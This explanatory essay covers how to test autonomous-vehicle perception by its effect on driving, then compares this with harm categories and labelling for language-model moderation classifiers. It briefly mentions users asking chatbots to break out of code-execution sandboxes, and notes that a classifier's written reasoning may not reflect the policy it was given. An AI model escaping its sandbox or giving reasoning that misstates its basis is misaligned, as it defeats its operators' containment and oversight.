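Suppose a test contains 100 pedestrians and the detector misses two of them. One has just stepped off the kerb 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 km/h. The other is 60 metres away, walking behind a concrete barrier that the car can't get past. Each miss lowers recall by one percentage point, but only the first could lead to a collision. With the braking figures from the earlier example, the car needs 5.4 metres to stop, so it will probably hit the first person unless the detector finds her within half a second.

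Some researchers therefore propose judging a perception error by its effect on the car's decisions. A risk budget limits how many dangerous errors a company can accept, and these methods try to determine which errors are dangerous. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition under which a perception error is unsafe if the car could have prevented a collision had the error not occurred. The car's speed then matters as much as the distance. At 50 km/h, the car would hit the first person even with perfect perception, so failing to detect her would not count as an unsafe perception error.

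Czarnecki and Salay apply the same idea to road surfaces. A slightly rough patch affects only comfort, while a big pothole affects safety, so the perception function has to detect the pothole more reliably. But when Hoss and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they still considered safety-aware testing of perception an open problem.

### Which objects must the function get right?

One approach draws a zone around the car and counts only the errors inside it. Topan and colleagues define two properties for such a zone:

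- **Complete:** every safety-critical object is in the zone.
- **Sound:** every object in the zone is safety-critical.

They consider completeness essential, because an incomplete zone would hide dangerous errors. An unsound zone only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

Their example concerns ghost vehicles. To prevent rear-end collisions, the requirement forbids ghosts that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds. The zone S contains every situation z in which the car could hit the ghost while braking no harder than that:

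S = {z : some steering and acceleration by the two vehicles leads from z to a collision before the car has stopped}

A situation consists of the two vehicles' relative position and heading, and the speed of each. The researchers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work backwards from all possible collisions, and store the results for a grid of 7.2 million situations. Looking up one object then takes 4.5 milliseconds.

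They compared this zone with a simple circle:

radius = stopping distance + allowance for the vehicle's size

At 10 m/s, with the delay and deceleration above, the radius is about 19 + 5 = 24 metres. An oncoming ghost 50 metres away, also travelling at 10 m/s, is outside the circle, but the two would together cover 53 metres in the 3.4 seconds the car takes to stop. A ghost 20 metres ahead that is driving away at 20 m/s is inside the circle, although the car could not catch it.

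On nuScenes, a detector reported 4,644 ghost vehicles, of which 305 were inside the circle and only 35 were inside the zone. According to a second table, whose totals don't quite match, 13 of those 35 were outside the circle, so a tester using the circle would have ignored them.

The zone is larger than it needs to be because the calculation treats all ground as drivable. A ghost behind a concrete barrier can therefore count as dangerous. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a follow-up, shrinks the zones by calculating them separately for different manoeuvres. The 2022 study covers only ghost vehicles and leaves pedestrians, cyclists and missed objects for later work.

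*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko et al., 2024) uses a narrower zone. It assumes that the car stays in its lane and uses a map to work out where the car could go. Its motion models allow a range of movements at each moment instead of predicting a single path. The map removes many irrelevant pedestrians from the test, but the result holds only while the car keeps to its lane. If the car swerves onto the verge to avoid an oncoming lorry, it may encounter a pedestrian whom the test left out.

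### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene. It receives the labelled objects the first time and the detected objects the second time. For several moments over about the next four seconds, it outputs a probability for each place where the car might be. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

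PKL = sum over future moments of D(P ‖ Q)

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over places of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a place under the plan made from the labels, and Q is its probability under the plan made from the detections. A perfect detector scores 0. The example below uses invented figures and simplifies the plan to one moment with two outcomes, stopping or driving on.

| Error | Chance of stopping, from labels | Chance of stopping, from detections | D(P ‖ Q) |
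|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the person 8 m ahead | 90% | 20% | 1.15 |
| Misses the person behind the barrier | 5% | 4% | 0.001 |
| Reports a ghost pedestrian | 20% | 90% | 1.36 |

The two misses lower recall equally, but their PKL scores differ by a factor of about 1,000. But the false detection scores worse than the missed person, even though a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a collision. PKL measures how much the plan changes, regardless of whether the change makes it more dangerous.

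Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and orientation. When they removed vehicles from the detections, PKL penalized the loss of close and fast vehicles more heavily, while the nuScenes score hardly changed. They also selected 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked crowdworkers which set was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task, and the errors were artificial, so the result is only moderate evidence that PKL reflects danger.

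Even a good ranking of detectors doesn't establish whether the best one is safe enough. Topan and colleagues make this criticism of planner-based scores in general, which help a developer choose between detectors but don't provide a limit to write into a requirement.

### The sensing condition in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a set of rules that define a safe distance and what a car must do when the distance becomes unsafe, such as braking at a minimum rate after a set response time. They prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules. A car can follow them only if it perceives its surroundings well enough, so the model also needs a condition on perception:

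Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

In this formula, s is the true situation and ŝ is the perceived one. The planner π chooses an action for the situation it receives, and Q measures how well the drive can still turn out after that action. The formula requires that acting on the perceived situation is nearly always almost as good as acting on the true one. The engineers choose ε, the loss they can tolerate, and δ, how often the loss may exceed ε.

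Suppose driving on towards the person 8 metres ahead loses 1,000 points more than braking, while braking for a ghost loses 5 points. With ε = 10, missing the person violates the condition, but reporting the ghost or missing the person behind the barrier doesn't. Unlike PKL, the condition evaluates each action in the true situation, so it distinguishes a dangerous change of plan from an inconvenient one.

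δ must be interpreted carefully, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car decides every 0.1 seconds, starting a lane change now is hardly better than waiting until the next decision. They therefore have the planner choose between longer actions, such as following the car in front. Testers face a similar problem with pedestrians.

Suppose the detector misses a woman standing in the lane from the moment the car is 60 metres away until it hits her. At 50 km/h, the car makes about 43 decisions in that time. Early misses cause no loss, because Q is calculated as if the car takes the best possible actions afterwards, and it could still brake later. If Q measures only whether a collision happens, the only decision with a loss is the last one at which the car could have stopped. That is about 2% of the decisions, so a requirement that allowed loss on up to 5% of decisions would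 permit the collision. The engineers would have to apply the limit to whole encounters instead.

Engineers can also use RSS to define relevance zones. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which first appeared in 2020, uses the RSS rules to derive the zones where a collision is possible and penalizes every undetected object in them. Its metric also accounts for how early and how well the detector finds each object. The paper notes that a good score doesn't guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe.

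### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which errors a particular controller can tolerate. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, start with an invariant, a condition that holds throughout the drive and guarantees safety. The contract C relates the true value g to the estimate ĝ:

If the invariant holds and C(g, ĝ) is true, then the invariant still holds after the controller acts on ĝ.

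In an invented example, the invariant is that the car's centre stays within 0.8 metres of the centre of the lane. At each step, the controller moves the car sideways by half of its estimated offset:

new offset = true offset − 0.5 × estimated offset

| True offset | Estimates that keep the car within 0.8 m |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.6 m to the left to 1.6 m to the right |
| 0.7 m to the right | 0.2 m to the left to 3.0 m to the right |

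In the middle of the lane, the controller tolerates an error of 1.6 metres in either direction. Near the right edge, an estimate more than 0.9 metres too far left would let the car leave the permitted area, while one 2 metres too far right only makes the car steer back more sharply. The tolerable error therefore depends on the car's position and the direction of the error, which a fixed limit such as 0.5 metres doesn't reflect.

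Astorga and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe if three conditions hold. The controller must preserve the invariant in a model of the environment when perception is perfect, the model must cover everything the real environment can do, and the perception function must satisfy the contract. Engineers can prove the first condition mathematically but can only test the third, because nobody can mathematically describe every image a camera might record.

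The researchers automatically generated contracts from 24,144 simulated images for a lane-tracking vehicle, divided into 40 regions by the vehicle's position and heading. When the vehicle drove at 2.5 to 3 m/s, their program found a contract for every region. That is only about 10 km/h, and a faster vehicle has less time to recover from an error. On new simulated drives, contracts of the same type correctly distinguished safe from unsafe estimates 99.9% of the time in regions where all the training examples had been safe, and 88.6% of the time in the other regions.

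The result also depended on the invariant, which at first required the vehicle always to move closer to the centre of its lane. When the vehicle was almost exactly in the centre, a tiny perception error could make it steer slightly the wrong way, which violated the invariant without endangering anyone. After the researchers relaxed the invariant near the centre, perception no longer had to avoid these harmless errors.

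A contract can also reveal an error that doesn't violate the invariant during the current drive. In one simulated scene, the vehicle was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but perception reported only two lanes and placed the vehicle in the left one. At low speed, the vehicle stayed within the invariant despite this error, but at higher speeds it would not have. The contract covers every speed that the invariant allows, so a tester could detect the problem even while the vehicle was driving slowly.

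### Later work on contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, generated contracts for landing an aircraft and flying a drone through a series of gates. Their method can also identify conditions, such as a low sun, that may make the flight unsafe.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends this from staying safe to reaching a goal. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its goal. The contract gives the range of outputs that perception might produce in each state, and the function must keep falling for all of them as the system approaches the goal. Engineers can then look for the conditions in which this holds and use them to define the ODD. The researchers applied the method to automated landing, using data from simulations and Google Earth.

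Two other methods use perception errors while the vehicle is moving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) starts with the perceived value and estimates how wrong it might be, so that the controller can leave a suitable margin. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract M that gives the set of possible readings for each true state x. For a reading y, a program looks up every state that could have produced it:

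possible states = {x : y is in M(x)}

Suppose a distance sensor can read up to 2 metres too low or 1 metre too high. If it reads 20 metres, the true distance is between 19 and 22 metres. The method uses a measure of risk to correct the estimate. For an obstacle ahead, the cautious choice would be 19 metres.

These contracts mostly concern positions and angles. A contract for a busy street would also have to cover people the perception system fails to detect. Its true value would then include a list of everyone the car must avoid, and someone would have to decide who belongs on that list.

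### Consistency conditions that need no labels

The methods so far need to know the true situation, at least during testing. Testers can also look for contradictions in the output itself. Spatio-temporal perception logic is a formal language for writing such conditions. It combines operators for time, such as "always" and "next", with operators for space, such as whether two boxes overlap. In simplified notation, one condition might be:

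□ ∀x [(pedestrian(x) ∧ distance(x) < 20) → ○ ∃y (pedestrian(y) ∧ id(y) = id(x) ∧ shift(x, y) < 0.5)]

This means that whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, the next frame must contain a pedestrian with the same identifier, less than 0.5 metres from the first one's position. At 10 frames per second, 0.5 metres per frame corresponds to 5 m/s, so someone walking would never break the condition. An engineer would have to add an exception for people who leave the camera's view.

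A program can check this condition on any recording, including millions of kilometres that nobody has labelled. In the Tempe crash, a similar condition would have flagged that the system kept changing the woman's class. But the condition applies only to objects the detector has reported. If the detector never reports a woman in a wheelchair, there is no x to check, so the condition still holds.

### What if the planner changes?

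Replacing the planner may change which perception errors matter. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges that this is true of all planner-based metrics and recommends comparing only scores obtained with the same planner. A company that updates its planner every month would therefore have to repeat its perception tests every month, and a supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers would need separate results for each.

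Engineers can avoid some of this work by writing the requirement for any planner that meets a minimum standard. Topan and colleagues' zone holds for any planner that reacts within 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more until the car stops. ISO 26262 has a workflow for components whose developers don't yet know the rest of the vehicle, and Hoss and colleagues suggest it might suit perception. The supplier would state its assumptions, and each carmaker would check that its planner meets them. If a carmaker's planner brakes at only 3 m/s², the braking distance from 10 m/s grows from 14.3 to 16.7 metres, and the supplier has to recalculate the zone.

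A weak planner can also hide perception errors. If it hardly reacts to cyclists, its plan will be much the same whether or not the detector finds them, and PKL will be close to 0. In Philion and colleagues' test, the planner's most likely position, chosen from squares 30 cm wide, was correct only 19% of the time and 1.27 metres off on average. They claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors in a way that people mostly agree with.

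Even with a good planner, PKL can miss errors that don't affect driving at the time. In one of the best-scoring scenes, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the detector reported several people who weren't there. The car would have waited anyway, so the errors had almost no effect on the score. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless taxi, for example, may need to detect people on the sidewalk accurately, and they don't recommend PKL as the only metric.

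*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* recommends verifying the planner before using it to score perception. A tester could also use several planners and count an error if any of their plans becomes unsafe. Testing with several planners wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share, so the tester still needs to check the detections directly. Hoss and colleagues cite a NHTSA framework that supports this, because the car's path alone may not show at what range the car detects obstacles or whether it classifies them correctly.

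### What if the prediction is wrong?

Whether an object is relevant depends on where it might go next. Topan and colleagues criticize earlier metrics for assuming too much about that movement. The RSS-based metric, for instance, treats another vehicle as critical if it would collide with the automated vehicle while both were braking. If one of them swerves instead, they may collide even though the metric classed the other vehicle as harmless.

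The same problem arises with pedestrians. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 2.8 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 metres, while a child running at 4 m/s covers about 11. A zone based on walking speed would therefore exclude a child playing 8 metres from the lane.

Engineers can allow for every physically possible movement, as Topan and colleagues do for vehicles. The zone then includes many people who will never come near the car, so the detector must meet a stricter requirement. Topan and colleagues consider this acceptable in a test. The zone only determines which errors count, whereas a planner that allowed for every possible movement would hardly be able to drive.

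The tester should also calculate relevance from reference measurements where possible. Suppose the detector reports that a girl on a moving kick scooter is standing still. If the tester uses that speed, the test may place her outside the relevant zone and ignore the speed error. A ghost, meaning a detected object that doesn't exist, has no true speed to measure, so Topan and colleagues suggest taking a weighted sum over the states it might be in.

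### Does the class still matter?

A car that keeps clear of every solid obstacle can locate them with an occupancy grid and doesn't need to know which ones are people. But most planners leave different margins for different kinds of object. A car may drive over a flattened cardboard box but not over a man who has collapsed in the road. In the RSS condition, Q has to give very different values to driving over each, so the description of the true situation must include whether the object is a person. Relevance zones would also depend on class because, as Topan and colleagues note, pedestrians and cyclists would need different motion models from the one used for vehicles.

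Tests of how perception errors affect driving usually rely on labels for what was in the scene, so gaps in the labels carry over to the results. If annotators left wheelchair users unlabelled and the detector also misses them, PKL compares two plans made without them and shows no difference. A tester can reduce this risk by labelling everything the car must not hit before deciding which class each object belongs to.

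A company can also use driving decisions to find out which disputes about classes it has to settle. In the earlier test with six children on kick scooters, the detector passed or failed depending on whether the children counted as pedestrians. A tester could run the planner twice on each scene, labelling the child first as a pedestrian and then as a rider. If the car keeps the same speed and distance both times, the label doesn't affect the driving in that scene. If the planner expects a pedestrian to move at 1.4 m/s and a rider at 3.5 m/s, it may brake for the rider but drive on past the pedestrian. The company then has to decide how to classify the child or change the planner so that it brakes in both cases. Whichever label the company chooses, failing to detect a child who has ridden into the lane 8 metres ahead is an unsafe error.

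## Do harm categories for language-model classifiers raise the same problem?

Online forums and companies that run chatbots also use software to recognize things that nobody can fully define. Their moderation classifiers are programs that decide whether a message breaks a written policy. The policy divides forbidden content into harm categories, such as hate, harassment and self-harm. Many of these classifiers are language models, the type of software behind chatbots.

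A developer gives Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, a conversation and a list of 14 categories. The classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the last message violates. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the list can include just the category names or also a description of each, which developers can rewrite for their own purposes.

### Three definitions of hate

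*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association, that measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers in 12 categories. MLCommons lists it on its website as version 1.0. Meta based Llama Guard 4 on an MLCommons taxonomy, but its description of hate in the model card differs from the one in the category text that developers can paste into their requests. The model card, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces, summarizes the model's training and test results.

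| Text | What counts as hate | Characteristics covered |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | Demeaning or dehumanizing people because of "sensitive, personal characteristics" | No list |
| Llama Guard 4 model card | The same | A closed list that includes race, religion, disability and sex |
| Llama Guard 4 category text | Content that is hateful because of protected characteristics, or that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" | The same list for hateful content, no limit for stereotypes |

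Suppose a chatbot writes, "Old people are too stupid to use a phone." Age isn't on Meta's list, so this isn't hate under the model card, but the category text forbids it as a negative stereotype. Under AILuminate, the answer depends on whether age is a sensitive characteristic, which the definition doesn't settle.

AILuminate and Meta's category text conflict on the sentence "Lawyers are all liars." AILuminate allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, while Meta's text, read literally, forbids a stereotype about lawyers as firmly as one about an ethnic group. Meta may not have intended this, but a developer who pastes in the text gives the classifier that rule.

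AILuminate's wording is ambiguous. It allows demeaning people "on any basis other than their sensitive personal characteristics" and then lists profession, political affiliation and criminal history in brackets as examples. These are presumably examples of the permitted bases, but an annotator could read them as examples of sensitive characteristics, which would reverse the rule. MLCommons could remove the ambiguity by moving the bracketed examples.

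OpenAI and AILuminate divide harms into different categories. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) uses OpenAI's official definitions for five domains, with hate and harassment as separate domains. AILuminate has no general harassment category and lists threats, intimidation and psychological abuse under nonviolent crimes. A cruel message about one person's clothes would fit most naturally under harassment in OpenAI's scheme, but someone using AILuminate would have to decide whether it amounts to psychological abuse.

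Even within one company, the same category name can cover different content. In one table of OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), "hate" also includes threatening harassment and extremist propaganda. Two scores for "hate" are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same definition. The Llama Guard 4 model card leaves out competing classifiers because they typically follow different policies.

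Researchers change the categories further when they reuse them. *CourtGuard* (2026) shortens Llama Guard 4's category text to a sentence about hateful content toward protected groups, dropping both the list and the stereotypes. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's hate and defamation categories so that each class has enough training examples. The nuScenes team merged police officers into "pedestrian" for a similar reason. In both cases, the merged label hides a difference that matters for the response. For example, a false claim about a named person may call for a correction, but a correction would not remedy an insult to an ethnic group.

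### From the policy to the labels

The policy text serves as a labelling guideline. MLCommons hired two companies to label chatbot answers. Three people judged each sampled answer, and the majority decided the label. Under the instructions, annotators must apply the policy whatever their own views, treat truly ambiguous content as benign, and flag cases they can't decide.

A planner needs the opposite default, since a car should treat an ambiguous shape in its lane as a person. MLCommons used the labels to develop an automatic evaluator and tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. *AILuminate* lists clearer guidelines and more annotators per answer among the improvements still to make.

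Annotators don't have to choose a category. An answer that endorses violence against an ethnic group could count as hate or as a violent crime, but they record only that it is unacceptable. This resembles labelling everything a car must not hit before deciding which objects are pedestrians. Not having to choose a category doesn't help with the sentence about lawyers, where the dispute is whether the answer is unacceptable at all.

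Another approach is to give borderline content its own label. NVIDIA's published category list for one classifier includes "Needs Caution". According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the "Defensive" version of an earlier classifier, Aegis-Guard, treats such content as unsafe, while the "Permissive" version treats it as safe.

Suppose a test contains 50 clearly unsafe messages and 100 that need caution. A classifier flags all 50 unsafe messages, 40 of the caution messages and nothing else. The defensive convention counts caution messages as unsafe, so the classifier's recall is 90 ÷ 150 = 60% and its precision is 100%. The permissive convention counts them as safe, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%. The scores depend on the convention, just as a pedestrian detector's scores depend on whether wheelchair users count as pedestrians.

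Harm categories also have open texture. Once chatbots could run programs, users could ask them to break out of the isolated environment where the code runs. A company could widen an existing category to cover this, since AILuminate already lists hacking under nonviolent crimes. Meta instead added a category, "Code Interpreter Abuse". An engineer faced with the first person in powered boots would have the same choice between widening "pedestrian" and adding a class.

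### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for labels. Descriptive labelling records what each annotator personally believes, like a survey. Prescriptive labelling asks all annotators to apply the one belief set out in the guideline. A researcher studying how opinions about hate differ needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice for content moderation.

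Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
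| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guideline | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced roughly 67% agreement, compared with the 74% observed. Annotators who had the short definition disagreed about as often as those who gave their personal opinion, and there was no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed on. Annotators applied a common rule only when they had the detailed guideline.

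High agreement doesn't make the rule right, and the experiment tested only one guideline on one collection of posts. Röttger and colleagues also say that no guideline can cover every case. They mention that Facebook's moderators worked with 300 pages of rules, according to a 2021 leak, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

In their view, the worst datasets are those whose creators never chose a purpose. The labels neither represent a range of opinions nor follow a consistent rule. A perception team can end up with such a dataset if it tells annotators only to "label all pedestrians". The team may believe it has a requirement when it has collected annotators' opinions about what "pedestrian" means.

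The distinction also clarifies what a split vote means. If 6 of 11 annotators in a survey call a child on a kick scooter a pedestrian, the result shows how people use the word. If the annotators were supposed to follow a guideline, either somebody misapplied it or it has a gap, and the team should find out which.

Perception teams could use both methods in turn. They could first ask people to label road users without any rules and note where the labels differ. They could then write rules for those cases and repeat the three-group experiment to check whether the rules improve agreement more than a one-line definition does. Neither method settles disputes over blurred images, a problem moderators rarely face because they can usually read the full message.

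### Classifiers that read the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models trained specifically to apply whatever written policy a developer supplies. The models take the policy as input and reason about it before labelling a message. A forum can therefore change a rule by editing a sentence, without relabelling thousands of examples and retraining the classifier. Llama Guard 4 also receives its categories in the request, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another classifier that works from written instructions.

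OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI classifier. A model could get scores this low even if it judged most individual policies correctly. For example, if a test used 15 policies and a model were right about each one 95% of the time, independently, it would be right about all 15 in 46% of cases. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

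On a public set of messages from 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI used its internal policies for this test but had to adapt one because of changes made after 2022. A model that applies the new rule correctly can therefore lose points on the old labels, as a detector can when a labelling guideline changes. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few labelled examples, and for uses where explained labels matter more than speed.

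*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with 1,000 conversations. A model had to read a policy and name every rule that the conversation violated. At the first level, the policies had about 16 rules that a model could check separately. The second level added exceptions and conditional rules. The third used policies rewritten with invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about harm. The table shows how often the models named exactly the right set of rules.

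| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict too. At the first level, GPT-5.5's labels differed from the benchmark's on only about 10% of the rules that either marked as violated. But the sharp drop at the second level matters in practice, because real policies contain many exceptions. The smaller model recovered most of the loss when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in combining the rules.

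Many of the mistakes were misreadings. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it, so it might count "It isn't true that old people can't learn" as a stereotype. Models also applied exceptions too readily because one phrase resembled the exception's condition. For example, a model might excuse an insult under AILuminate's education exception just because the user mentioned a history lesson.

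Other language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct labels by majority vote. Experts then reviewed a sample and removed cases they found ambiguous. Their agreement with the labels was above 90%, which is reassuring, but the review also made the benchmark easier by removing some of the borderline messages on which careful people would disagree.

Developers can edit a policy without retraining the classifier, but the policy still has to be interpreted. A forum that changes its rule on stereotypes still needs newly labelled messages to test whether the classifier follows the new rule. That rule will also contain words such as "demean", which the model now has to interpret in each case. Disagreement between annotators about a word lowers kappa, a measure of their agreement, but a single model that always gives the same answer can make a doubtful case look settled.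 A developer could look for such cases by rewording the policy without changing its meaning and checking which verdicts change.

The model's written reasoning can help show how it interpreted a word. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### Where the comparison fails

People can establish whether a car hit a child on a scooter, however annotators labeled her, and engineers can work backwards from that outcome to a stopping distance and a tolerable miss rate. The hate category has no comparable measurement, and MLCommons says it did not develop its taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Some other harm categories are closer to perception, since anyone can check whether a chatbot gave the wrong date for an election.

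MLCommons has no measurable outcome to grade against, so it grades most chatbots by comparing them with a reference system based on the best-scoring small, openly available models. If 2% of the reference system's answers are violations, a chatbot with 2.5% is "Good". If the reference system improves to 1%, the same chatbot is only "Fair", although its answers are no more harmful. The top grade has a fixed limit of 0.1% violations, but that limit is a target for the industry and isn't based on an accepted rate of harm.

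People also disagree about what harm categories should forbid. Two engineers may argue over whether a child counts as a pedestrian while agreeing that the car must not hit her, so they can skip the argument by requiring the car to avoid every solid obstacle. A similarly broad rule doesn't work for moderation, because a forum that blocked every message mentioning religion would catch the hateful ones but also silence believers, critics and people reporting abuse.

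The choice of annotators and rule-writers therefore matters more. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. They warn that a guideline can leave out minority views if the people concerned have no part in writing it. MLCommons acknowledges that its prompts and guidelines follow US cultural norms and that it held no public consultation.

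Users also change their wording in response to the rule. If a forum bans an insult, some users will replace it with a harmless word that regular readers will understand as the insult. Pedestrians, by contrast, don't change their clothes because an engineer has revised a definition. A list of banned words is the easiest rule to test, but it goes out of date because enforcing it pushes users to words that aren't on it. A rule about what a message means lasts longer, but it leaves annotators and classifiers with more to interpret.
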